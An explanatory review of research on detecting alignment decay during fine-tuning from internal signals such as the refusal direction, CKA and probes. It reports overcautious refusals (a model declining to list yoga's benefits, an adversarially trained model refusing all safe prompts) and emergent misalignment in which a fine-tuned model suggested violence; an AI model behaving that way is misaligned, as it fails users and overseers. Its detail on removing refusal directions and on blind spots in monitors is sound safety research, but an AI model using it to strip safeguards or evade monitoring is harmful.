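# Internal signals as early warnings of alignment decay during fine-tuning

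## Why fine-tuning is monitored from the inside, and what a good signal must do

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. For example, a firm that wants a model to answer questions about its products might train it briefly on a few thousand examples of the answers it wants. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply, and also affects its behaviour outside the task. It can weaken the effects of safety training, an earlier stage in which developers use human preferences and written principles to make the model decline harmful requests. Alignment decay is the loss of such behaviour through further training. Researchers want to detect it during a training run, and in 2025 and 2026 many looked for signs of it in the model's internal computations. Most of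 their experiments used open models with 1 to 27 billion weights, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

### What safety training leaves, and how harmless data wears it away

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), which is a vector of a few thousand numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, and activations lie further along that direction when the prompt involves the concept. The distance along it is called the projection. Researchers find the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing this single direction removes refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) concludes from this result that refusal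 has a thin internal basis. Further training might well disturb it.

Much of this further training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix W untouched and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A and B are thin matrices of rank r, and α sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. During fine-tuning, the training program periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers compare each checkpoint with the aligned reference, a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Drift is the change in any measured internal quantity relative to that reference.

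Alignment can decay even when the training data contains no harmful text. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions and answers from the public Dolly dataset. They had already identified the direction in which the weights move when the model is trained on harmful answers, and they found that the harmless run moved steadily in the same direction. Their score for the safety of the model's answers fell from about 5 to below 1, slowly at first and then fast. When the score had dropped only to 4, the weights had already covered much of the distance. Five other pairings of model and dataset showed the same drift, though in at least one of them safety declined more evenly.

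It is less settled why training on ordinary answers would weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model refuses some harmless prompts because they look like harmful ones, and that training it to answer these prompts helpfully teaches it to refuse less in general. In their tests, ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. The damage was large in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around safety training. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with, was 0.058 before harmless fine-tuning and 0.500 after it.

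### The cost and noise of testing behaviour

The direct way to detect decay is to send harmful prompts to every checkpoint and count how often it complies. The checkpoint must generate a full answer to each prompt, and a second model must then grade it. Reading activations takes much less computation. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran 115 neutral prompts once through each checkpoint, without generating or grading answers. They first had to calibrate their monitor on runs whose behaviour they had already tested, so the method saves more computation as it is used on more later runs.

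Behavioural scores are also unsteady, and fine-tuning makes them more so. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, two public sets of everyday instructions. The examples included no safety-related questions. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the data), with a checkpoint saved after each epoch, and was repeated with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. With an added control, this made 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, and used an automatic judge to measure the share it fulfilled.

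Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise varied by chance. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model might score 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, a gap of about 40 prompts out of 440. Scores also varied when the test was repeated five times on a single checkpoint, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no visible difference to the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have reached a different conclusion about temperature.

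In the control, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the main cause of decay is the newness of the content rather than the mechanics of LoRA. The study covers two small models and one English benchmark, so its exact spreads can't be used to predict those in other set-ups.

Some of the noise in refusal tests exists before fine-tuning. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed with these settings for 18% to 28% of the prompts. The share also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found such changes on 32% of prompts and another on 27%.

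Then there is plain sampling error, which remains even if every verdict is correct. Suppose a checkpoint fails on a fraction p of harmful prompts and a team tries n independent ones. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 0.05:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to existing safety tests. With zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%.

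Real test sets give less precise estimates than the formula implies, because many of their prompts are variations on one another. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur calculates, the effective sample shrinks to about 29% of its nominal size. Comparing two checkpoints is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. Nghiem and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints per run, which at that sample size would require about 48,000 answers per run, each needing a verdict.

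Once decay is severe, a few dozen prompts are enough to distinguish 6% compliance from 50%. Testing takes many more prompts in the early stage, when failures are still rare and a warning would be most useful.

### Three claims behind "predicts decay"

Papers often report that an internal signal predicts alignment decay, but this can mean three claims of different strength. The signal may rank finished models, with more drift corresponding to less safety. It may flag checkpoints whose behaviour is already bad, so that only flagged checkpoints need the full test. Or it may lead, changing before the behaviour does. Ranking is enough for choosing among finished models, but stopping a run before any harm appears requires a signal that leads.

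Researchers score early-warning claims as in this hypothetical run. A team saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, counts a checkpoint as bad when its attack success rate exceeds 10%, and sets an alarm for drift above 0.40.

| Training step (invented data) | Attack success rate | Drift | Bad? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.10 | no | no |
| 200 | 3% | 0.15 | no | no |
| 300 | 5% | 0.45 | no | yes |
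| 400 | 4% | 0.30 | no | no |
| 500 | 12% | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 600 | 15% | 0.35 | yes | no |
| 700 | 22% | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 800 | 30% | 0.70 | yes | yes |

The false negative rate is the share of bad checkpoints that raise no alarm. Here it is one in four, or 25%, because the bad checkpoint at step 600 raised none. The false positive rate is the share of good checkpoints that raise an alarm, also 25%, because the good checkpoint at step 300 raised one. Both rates change if the team moves the alarm threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad checkpoint has a higher drift than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In this run the bad checkpoint has the higher drift in 15 of 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.94. Rank correlation compares the order of the checkpoints by drift with their order by attack success rate, and runs from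 −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In this run it is 0.93. Lead time is the number of steps by which the signal crosses its threshold before the behaviour crosses its own, here 500 − 300 = 200.

These scores are good, but the step number alone would score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and an AUROC of 1, because harm and drift both tend to grow during training. A single harmful run therefore can't show whether a signal tracks harm or only training time. The test also has to include harmless runs, in which the model drifts but its behaviour doesn't change.

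The alarm at step 300 is also both a false positive and the source of the whole lead time. Similarly, in the real data of Nghiem and colleagues, all five false positives of their best monitor fell in runs that later turned bad. Lowering the threshold can increase lead time, but it can also add false positives. With the alarm at 0.12, the invented run gives a warning 300 steps ahead but flags three of the four good checkpoints. An insensitive behavioural test also makes the lead time look longer, because it detects the change in behaviour late. Lead times mean little without the false positive rate and the number of test prompts.

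Good ranking and flagging do not guarantee early warning. The same monitor reached an AUROC of 0.989 and missed 1.8% of bad checkpoints, yet its alarm came before the change in behaviour in only four of 24 runs.

### Lost refusal and emergent misalignment

"Bad" has so far meant that the model complies with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also cause a different failure, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow, flawed dataset leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. Unlike a model that has only lost its refusals, an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice to someone who asks an innocent question.

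The strongest evidence that loss of refusal and broad misalignment can occur separately is an experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). It used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful queries. Fine-tuning this model on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, to a degree similar to the safety-trained version. A monitor that watches only for loss of refusal would have had little to detect in that model. The reverse is just as likely, since a model can stop refusing harmful queries without producing anything malicious unprompted.

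Emergent misalignment is also harder to score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, and that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. Its own benchmark uses 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous content, and tracks refusal separately. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate differed substantially in which behaviours had changed. A signal's low false negative rate therefore holds only for the behavioural test used to measure it.

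### The four signals

Researchers have concentrated on four signals. The first is the persistence of the refusal direction, meaning whether the direction computed at a checkpoint still points the same way as in the aligned reference model, and whether harmful prompts still project as far along it. The second is activation similarity, which compares the two models' activations on the same prompts, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the models arrange those prompts. The third is KL divergence, which needs only output probabilities and measures how far a checkpoint's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference's, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The fourth is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the reference's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts and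 then apply to later checkpoints without retraining.

Probes take almost no extra compute when the model has already computed the activations. But a probe is fitted to the internal geometry of one checkpoint, a weakness that *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) takes as its starting point. When a probe's accuracy drops, the model may have become less safe, or its activations may only have been rearranged.

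## Whether the refusal direction persists

Of the four signals, the refusal direction has the clearest link to behaviour, because removing it stops a model from refusing. Fine-tuning that damages this direction should therefore weaken refusals. This is hard to test because papers use "drift" for at least three different measurements, and a model can drift far on one and not at all on another.

### Extracting the direction and checking what it controls

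The standard method for finding the refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept another 32 of each for validation. They ran the model on every prompt and recorded its activations at each layer for the few tokens that follow the user's text. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. They are the same for every prompt, and the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them.

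For each layer and each of these token positions, the researchers averaged the activations over the harmful prompts (μ) and over the harmless prompts (ν), and subtracted:

r = μ − ν

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. Normalising a candidate, r̂ = r/‖r‖, divides it by its length and leaves only its direction. The length also matters because it is the distance between the two averages.

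A difference in averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their subject or wording. The recipe therefore includes a causal check, made of two interventions on an activation x:

adding: x′ = x + r

removing: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The researchers added each candidate vector at the layer it came from and removed it at every layer. They chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might represent only the opening words of a refusal. To save time, they measured refusal at this stage by the probability that the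 first token would be one that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating full answers.

The best vector came from layer 12 at the first closing marker in Llama 3 8B, and from layer 17 at the last closing marker in Qwen 7B.

Permanently removing the direction from Qwen 7B's weights raised its compliance with 159 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, from 7% to 79%. The same change raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 0% to 23% with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that stresses safety, and to 80% without that prompt. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

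All of this describes a model at one moment. Researchers who follow a model through fine-tuning will get different measurements depending on whether they keep the layer, token and vector from the aligned reference or extract a new vector at each checkpoint, and on whether they also repeat the search for the best layer.

### Three measurements that share a name

Let r₀ be the vector from the aligned reference and rₜ the vector from a later checkpoint, both extracted with the same prompts at the same layer and token.

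The **cosine** compares the old direction with the new one:

cos θ = (r₀ · rₜ) / (‖r₀‖ ‖rₜ‖)

It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their lengths have no effect on it.

The **projection** measures how far the checkpoint's activations extend along the old direction, so it requires no new extraction. It is r̂₀ · μₜ for harmful prompts and r̂₀ · νₜ for harmless prompts, and the gap is the difference between the two.

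Researchers who think that refusal depends on several directions use the **subspace angle**. They extract a small set of directions from each model and measure how far the space those directions span has rotated from one model to the other. Two such spaces have several angles between them, called principal angles, and papers report either the largest or an average.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how these numbers can diverge. In the aligned reference, the average harmful prompt lies at (4, 0) and the average harmless prompt at (0, 0), so the refusal direction runs along the horizontal axis and the gap is 4.

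| Effect of fine-tuning (invented) | Harmful average | Harmless average | Cosine | Harmful projection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful signal weakens | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful signal turns | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless prompts start to look harmful | (4, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

When the harmful signal weakens, the later layers receive a much fainter cue that a request is harmful, so refusals will probably fall even though the cosine is still 1. When the signal turns, the new direction lies 37° from the old one, but harmful prompts extend as far along the old direction as before. If the later layers respond only to the old direction, the model will go on refusing. In the last row, the gap shrinks exactly as it did when the harmful signal weakened, but the model will probably refuse too much. Only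 the separate projections distinguish these two cases.

The gap on the old direction equals the length of the new vector times the cosine, ‖rₜ‖ cos θ. In the third row this is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The gap can therefore stay the same while the direction rotates, if the new vector grows enough to compensate. The subspace angle, like the cosine, ignores length. With one direction in each set, it is the angle whose cosine the formula gives.

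Sampling error also affects the cosine, because both vectors are estimated from a limited number of prompts. Suppose each estimate has an error of length 1, perpendicular to the true direction and to the other error. If the gap stays at 4, the measured cosine is 16/17, or 0.94. If fine-tuning shrinks the gap to 1.5 without turning the true direction, the measured cosine is about 0.81, so a weaker signal can look like a rotation. Using the same prompts each time makes the two errors partly cancel. Extracting the reference direction twice, from different halves of the prompt set, shows how low the cosine goes without any training.

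### Drift and lost refusals in the same runs

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the refusal direction moves as refusals disappear. They used LoRA to fine-tune the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs. The training data combined 6,659 worked reasoning problems with 10,000 everyday exchanges from Alpaca, with no harmful examples added. At intervals, they extracted the refusal direction again at every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

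The refusal direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the loss is highest at the start, so the weights change most then. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two LLaMA models, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers and still strong in the deep ones. Over the same training, the average attack success rate on six sets of harmful prompts and jailbreaks rose from 6% to 61% in LLaMA-2, from 6% to 71% in LLaMA-3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

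Two things can change together during training without being related, so the researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalised any change in how far the activations on the training text extended along the original refusal direction. In one version, a mild penalty applied throughout training. In another, a penalty about ten times stronger applied only in the early epochs, and ordinary training followed.

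| Attack success rate | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

The penalty also kept the cosine closer to 1, and accuracy on the reasoning task hardly changed. Part of the effect in the last row came from the safety examples, which cut LLaMA-2's attack success rate from 61% to 35% without any penalty.

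This is good evidence that movement along the refusal direction contributes to the loss of refusals. It is much weaker evidence that the size of the drift predicts the size of the loss. A penalty shows what happens when training holds a quantity still. A monitor has to work in runs where nobody holds it still, and where a model may also lose its refusals in other ways. The LLaMA-3 column shows how loose the connection can be: the mild penalty reduced drift in that model too, yet the attack success rate fell only from 71% to 63%. The stronger penalties also slow learning in general, as Du and colleagues found when they left them on and task accuracy suffered. An equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit belongs to this direction in particular. (The use of such signals as training penalties comes up again in "From a signal to a decision".)

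Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured all three quantities in one run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples, and described refusal with a small set of directions instead of one. With B₀ as the matrix whose columns are the reference directions, and h as the activation on a harmful prompt, they tracked:

- the projected magnitude, ‖B₀ᵀh‖, which is how far the activation extends into the old refusal subspace
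- the alignment, which is that magnitude divided by the length of h, so that a general shrinking of activations does not count as lost refusal
- the subspace drift, 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*, where Bₜ holds the k directions extracted from the checkpoint

The last formula equals one minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular.

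During training, the projected magnitude and the alignment fell, while the subspace drift and the attack success rate rose together. By the end, the model complied with about 70% to 75% of the requests in three public test sets. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also estimated how much of each training step pushed activations along the refusal subspace, and that share increased sharply. So the fine-tuning was acting on the refusal directions themselves as well as on the directions around them.

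They then built a method that leaves the model's weights frozen, learns small edits to its activations, and penalises the part of each edit that falls inside the old refusal subspace. After training on the same ten harmful examples, this model complied with at most 2% of the requests. It was less accurate on school mathematics problems, scoring 67% against 76% with LoRA. The penalty is not the only difference between the two methods, since LoRA also alters the weights. However, learned edits without the penalty also destroyed refusal quickly, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the difference in compliance.

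This was a single harmful run, though, so the step number would probably have tracked the attack success rate about as well.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) adds a similar result for models that write code. Harmful fine-tuning turned the directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4°, and a defence applied during training reduced this to 20.4°. Across five models, the probability of opening an answer with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning, between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning without the defence, and between 0.34 and 0.77 after fine-tuning with it. Here too, drift differed between a severe attack and a successful defence, but a monitor has to distinguish much smaller differences than that.

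### Twenty public fine-tunes

The results are less encouraging for using drift to rank models that different people have trained for different purposes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined 20 models published on Hugging Face, a public repository. Eight descended from Llama-3.2-1B, four from Qwen3-1.7B, four from Llama-3.1-8B and four from Qwen3.5-27B. Some wrote code or called software tools, some screened other models' output, and the makers of a few had tried to remove refusals. For each model, Han and Takahashi extracted the refusal direction at one layer near the middle and computed its cosine with the direction in the official instruction-tuned model of the same family.

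The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but they predicted behaviour poorly. Han and Takahashi scored every model on 15 benchmarks and calculated how much worse it was than the official model. If the cosine were a useful signal, a higher value would go with a smaller drop in performance, giving a strongly negative rank correlation. The correlation was about −0.23 for the twelve models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, −0.45 for the eight small Llama models alone, and at most 0.3 in magnitude for all 20 models together. They concluded that this kind of geometry should not decide whether a model is fit to release.

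The outcome measure may hide part of the link because it averages four scores: safety against harmful requests, safety against requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. No theory of the refusal direction predicts that it tracks general ability, and changes in the four scores can cancel. One Qwen model, trained to call software tools, became 18 points safer and 30 points worse at answering harmless requests, but its average fell by only about 1 point. Its cosine had fallen to 0.71, which looks like a false alarm if judged by the average, although the separate scores show a large change that the cosine correctly detected.

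Han and Takahashi publish separate scores for the twelve smaller models, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the score for harmful requests alone. The rank correlation is then about −0.83 for the eight Llama models and −0.49 for all twelve. One of the eight is the base model from before instruction tuning, not a fine-tune in the usual sense, and without it the correlation is still −0.77. These figures are better, but eight models are very few, and choosing the outcome after seeing the data tends to inflate a correlation. They suggest that the cosine carries some information about refusal within one family of models, and less across families.

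The paper also gives the separation between harmful and harmless activations in each model, as a share of the separation in the official one. Against the same safety score, this measure yields about −0.88 for the Llama models and −0.43 for all twelve, so it does no better or worse than the cosine. (How separation behaves in models that someone has deliberately modified belongs to the section on probes.)

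Some models don't fit this pattern. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen model trained on programming problems, kept a cosine of 0.97 and 95% of the original separation but lost 13 points of safety. A Llama model trained to write code had a cosine of just 0.41 but lost only 3 points.

The cosine also agreed with the behaviour of a Llama model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals. The model's cosine was 1.00, which would be alarming if the attempt had worked, but it lost only 2 points on safety. On these tests, its refusals were still largely there.

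A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that its maker had trained for jailbreaking also scored exactly 1.00, because its LoRA weights changed only layers 48 to 63 and Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28. Changes to later layers can't alter the activations at layer 28 on the same prompt, so projections and subspace angles there would not have changed either. Monitoring fine-tuning this way requires measuring at or after the layers that the training changes.

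The choice of layer matters in ordinary cases too. For several models, moving to another layer or averaging over a different number of final tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5, more than half of the range across the panel, without any change to the model. The behavioural scores are also noisy. Three judge models graded each answer, but all three agreed on only 22% of answers, and in some families switching judges turned a measured safety improvement into a decline. Noise in either measure weakens a correlation, so the panel probably understates the true link between the cosine and behaviour. It is still the best available evidence of how useful the cosine is for models from unknown sources.

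Han and Takahashi also measured how closely the weight changes aligned with the refusal direction. In the smaller models, the overlap was about what a random direction would give. Most of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights is in other directions, so refusals could weaken in ways that a single direction does not capture.

### When control moves to another layer

Besides turning the refusal direction, fine-tuning can change which layer is best for controlling refusal. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B in two separate runs of 500 steps each. One run used ordinary fine-tuning on general conversations. The other used adversarial training, in which an automatic attack keeps producing new jailbreaks and the model learns to refuse them.

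At five points in each run, the researchers searched again for the direction that best controlled refusal. Like Arditi and colleagues, they accepted only directions whose removal barely changed the output on safe prompts. They also measured how far the three-dimensional refusal subspace had rotated since the first point. The largest principal angle at step 500 was 53° in the ordinary run and 43° in the adversarial run, and the attack success rates were 58% and 25%, respectively.

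Lan and colleagues argue that comparing the two endpoints, which suggests that more drift means less safety, hides what happened during training. In the ordinary run, the attack success rate was already 64% at the first measurement, and the model became, if anything, slightly harder to attack while the subspace turned by 53°. In the adversarial run, the rate was zero for the first 100 steps because the model refused everything, including all the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution. By step 500 it refused only 23% of those safe prompts, and the attacks worked again. When the researchers regenerated the attacks against that checkpoint, 61% succeeded.

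In the adversarial run, the best refusal direction was in layer 23 or 24 until step 100 and had moved to layer 0 by step 250. In the ordinary run, it had moved there by step 50. A monitor fixed at layer 24 would have missed the move. Lan and colleagues note that the late layers could still tell harmful prompts from safe ones afterward, so a measure of separation there might have looked normal.

How strongly the best direction controlled refusal was more informative than its angle. Lan and colleagues score each candidate direction partly on this control, and in the adversarial run that part of the score fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20 as the attacks began to succeed again.

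The direction's role also changed. In the models Arditi and colleagues studied, removing the direction stopped refusals. At step 500 of the adversarial run, removing the three-dimensional subspace instead raised the share of safe prompts that the model refused from 23% to 97%, and the fixed set of attacks stopped working. Subtracting one average from another produces a vector at any checkpoint, but only repeating the causal check can establish whether that vector still has the same effect.

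Several features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. It used one model and one random seed for each kind of training. Each run was compared with its earliest checkpoint that refused reliably, at step 5 in the ordinary run and step 30 in the adversarial run, so the model was still learning to refuse rather than losing a long-held habit. Lan and colleagues built a separate set of candidate directions for each run, and they warn against treating geometry scores from the two runs, which include the 53° and the 43°, as if they were on one scale.

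The original model's refusal direction can still produce refusals after fine-tuning, even when the layer where it works best has changed. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token at which the usual search finds the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers took the direction from the original model and strengthened it in the weights at the fine-tuned model's new layer. The success score of GCG, an automatic attack that searches for strings of text that defeat refusals, fell from 31 to 4.

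### Which quantity to track

The projection on the old direction is the most useful of the three measures, provided that a monitor records it separately for harmful and harmless prompts. It doesn't require extracting a new direction at each checkpoint, so it avoids the error that a second estimate adds to the cosine. A falling projection for harmful prompts suggests that the model is losing refusals, and a rising projection for harmless prompts suggests that it is refusing too readily. The gap alone does not distinguish these changes, and the cosine does not measure either. Weak experimental evidence also supports using the projection. It fell as attacks succeeded in the run of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, and Du and colleagues held it constant when they preserved refusals.

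The cosine is a useful check on the projection. If it falls while the projections hold steady, as in the (4, 3) case, the model may no longer be using the frozen direction, which is a reason to repeat the causal check. The subspace angle adds little to this. In Lan and colleagues' model, the candidate directions were so similar that together they covered little more than one dimension, so the subspace was close to a single direction.

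Since control of refusal can move between layers, the projection should be measured at several layers, including at least one after the last layer that training changes. The alarm threshold also has to come from runs of the same model family with the same layer and prompts. In the panel of public models, a model with a cosine of 0.97 lost 13 points of safety and one with a cosine of 0.41 lost 3, so no common cut-off would have flagged the first without also flagging the second.

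## How similar activations stay to those of the aligned model

Much of what fine-tuning changes lies outside the refusal direction, so many researchers compare whole activations instead of choosing a direction in advance. They run the same prompts through a checkpoint and the aligned model, take the activations at the same layer and token, and reduce the difference to one number. Some of these measures can stay exactly the same while a model loses all its refusals.

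### Five measures

Write h₀(x) for the reference's activation on a prompt x, and h(x) for the checkpoint's. The simplest measure is the mean distance between them:

D = average over prompts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

D grows when activations move in any direction, so learning a new task and losing refusals can produce similar values. Its scale also varies with the model and the layer.

Cosine similarity is the average of (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖). It is the cosine from the previous section, applied to activations instead of refusal directions.

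To concentrate on safety, some researchers take from the reference a small set of directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and count only the movement inside the space these directions span. With the directions as the columns of a matrix U:

subspace drift = average over prompts of ‖Uᵀ(h(x) − h₀(x))‖

Dividing this by D gives the share of all movement that falls inside the subspace. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used "subspace drift" to mean the rotation of the directions themselves, whereas here the directions stay fixed and the activations move. The sign of the movement has no effect, so movement towards refusal counts as much as movement away from it.

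The Fisher score measures how well one model separates the two kinds of prompt. Let μ and ν again be the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and let s₁ and s₂ be the average distances of individual prompts from their own group's average:

F = ‖μ − ν‖ / (s₁ + s₂)

It doesn't matter to this score where the two groups lie, or in which direction they differ.

CKA compares the arrangement of the prompts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the study of neural networks. Put the reference's activations on n prompts into a matrix X with one row per prompt, do the same for the checkpoint with Y, and subtract from each column its average. Then:

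CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Equivalently, CKA is the cosine similarity between two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, one for each model. Each table contains the dot products between the activations for every pair of prompts, so CKA depends only on how the prompts' activations lie relative to one another.

### How refusals can disappear at a CKA of 1

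If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, each column's average shifts by the matching entry of c, and subtracting the averages removes the shift. This leaves Y as it was before fine-tuning, so CKA is 1.

CKA is also 1 if fine-tuning rotates every activation in the same way. A rotation multiplies each row of Y by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity, so the new table of dot products is YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ, the same as before. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change CKA either, because the number cancels in the fraction.

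Two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same job with differently rotated activations, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted a comparison that rates such networks as similar. Each network's later layers have adapted to its own activations. But a lightly fine-tuned model still has nearly the same later layers as its reference, so activations that have moved may no longer have the same effect.

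In an invented example, a layer has two dimensions. Two harmful prompts have activations at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and two harmless ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The later layers produce a refusal whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2, so the safety subspace is the horizontal axis.

| Effect of fine-tuning (invented) | Mean distance | Subspace drift | Cosine | Fisher score | CKA | Still refuses harmful prompts? |
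|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| All points move 3 to the left | 3 | 3 | 0.59 | 2 | 1 | no |
| All points move 3 upwards | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| All points rotate by 90° | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Only harmful points move 3 to the left | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.47 | no |

When all the points move left, the harmful prompts end up at 1 on the horizontal axis, below the boundary, and the model complies with them. The four points still form the same rectangle, so neither CKA nor the Fisher score changes. An upward move of the same size does no harm, but gives the same distance and a lower cosine. Subspace drift distinguishes these two moves, but it would also be 3 if all the points moved right, which would make the model refuse everything. The separate projections from the previous section distinguish all three moves.

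CKA does fall in the last row, where only the activations for harmful prompts move. But that change has the smallest distance and the highest cosine similarity of the four, so a monitor based on either measure would rate it the mildest.

Something like the uniform shift happens in real models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, a frozen probe usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its old threshold often did little better than chance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats a CKA of 1 as meaning that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged. This is too strong, because a uniform shift also leaves CKA at 1.

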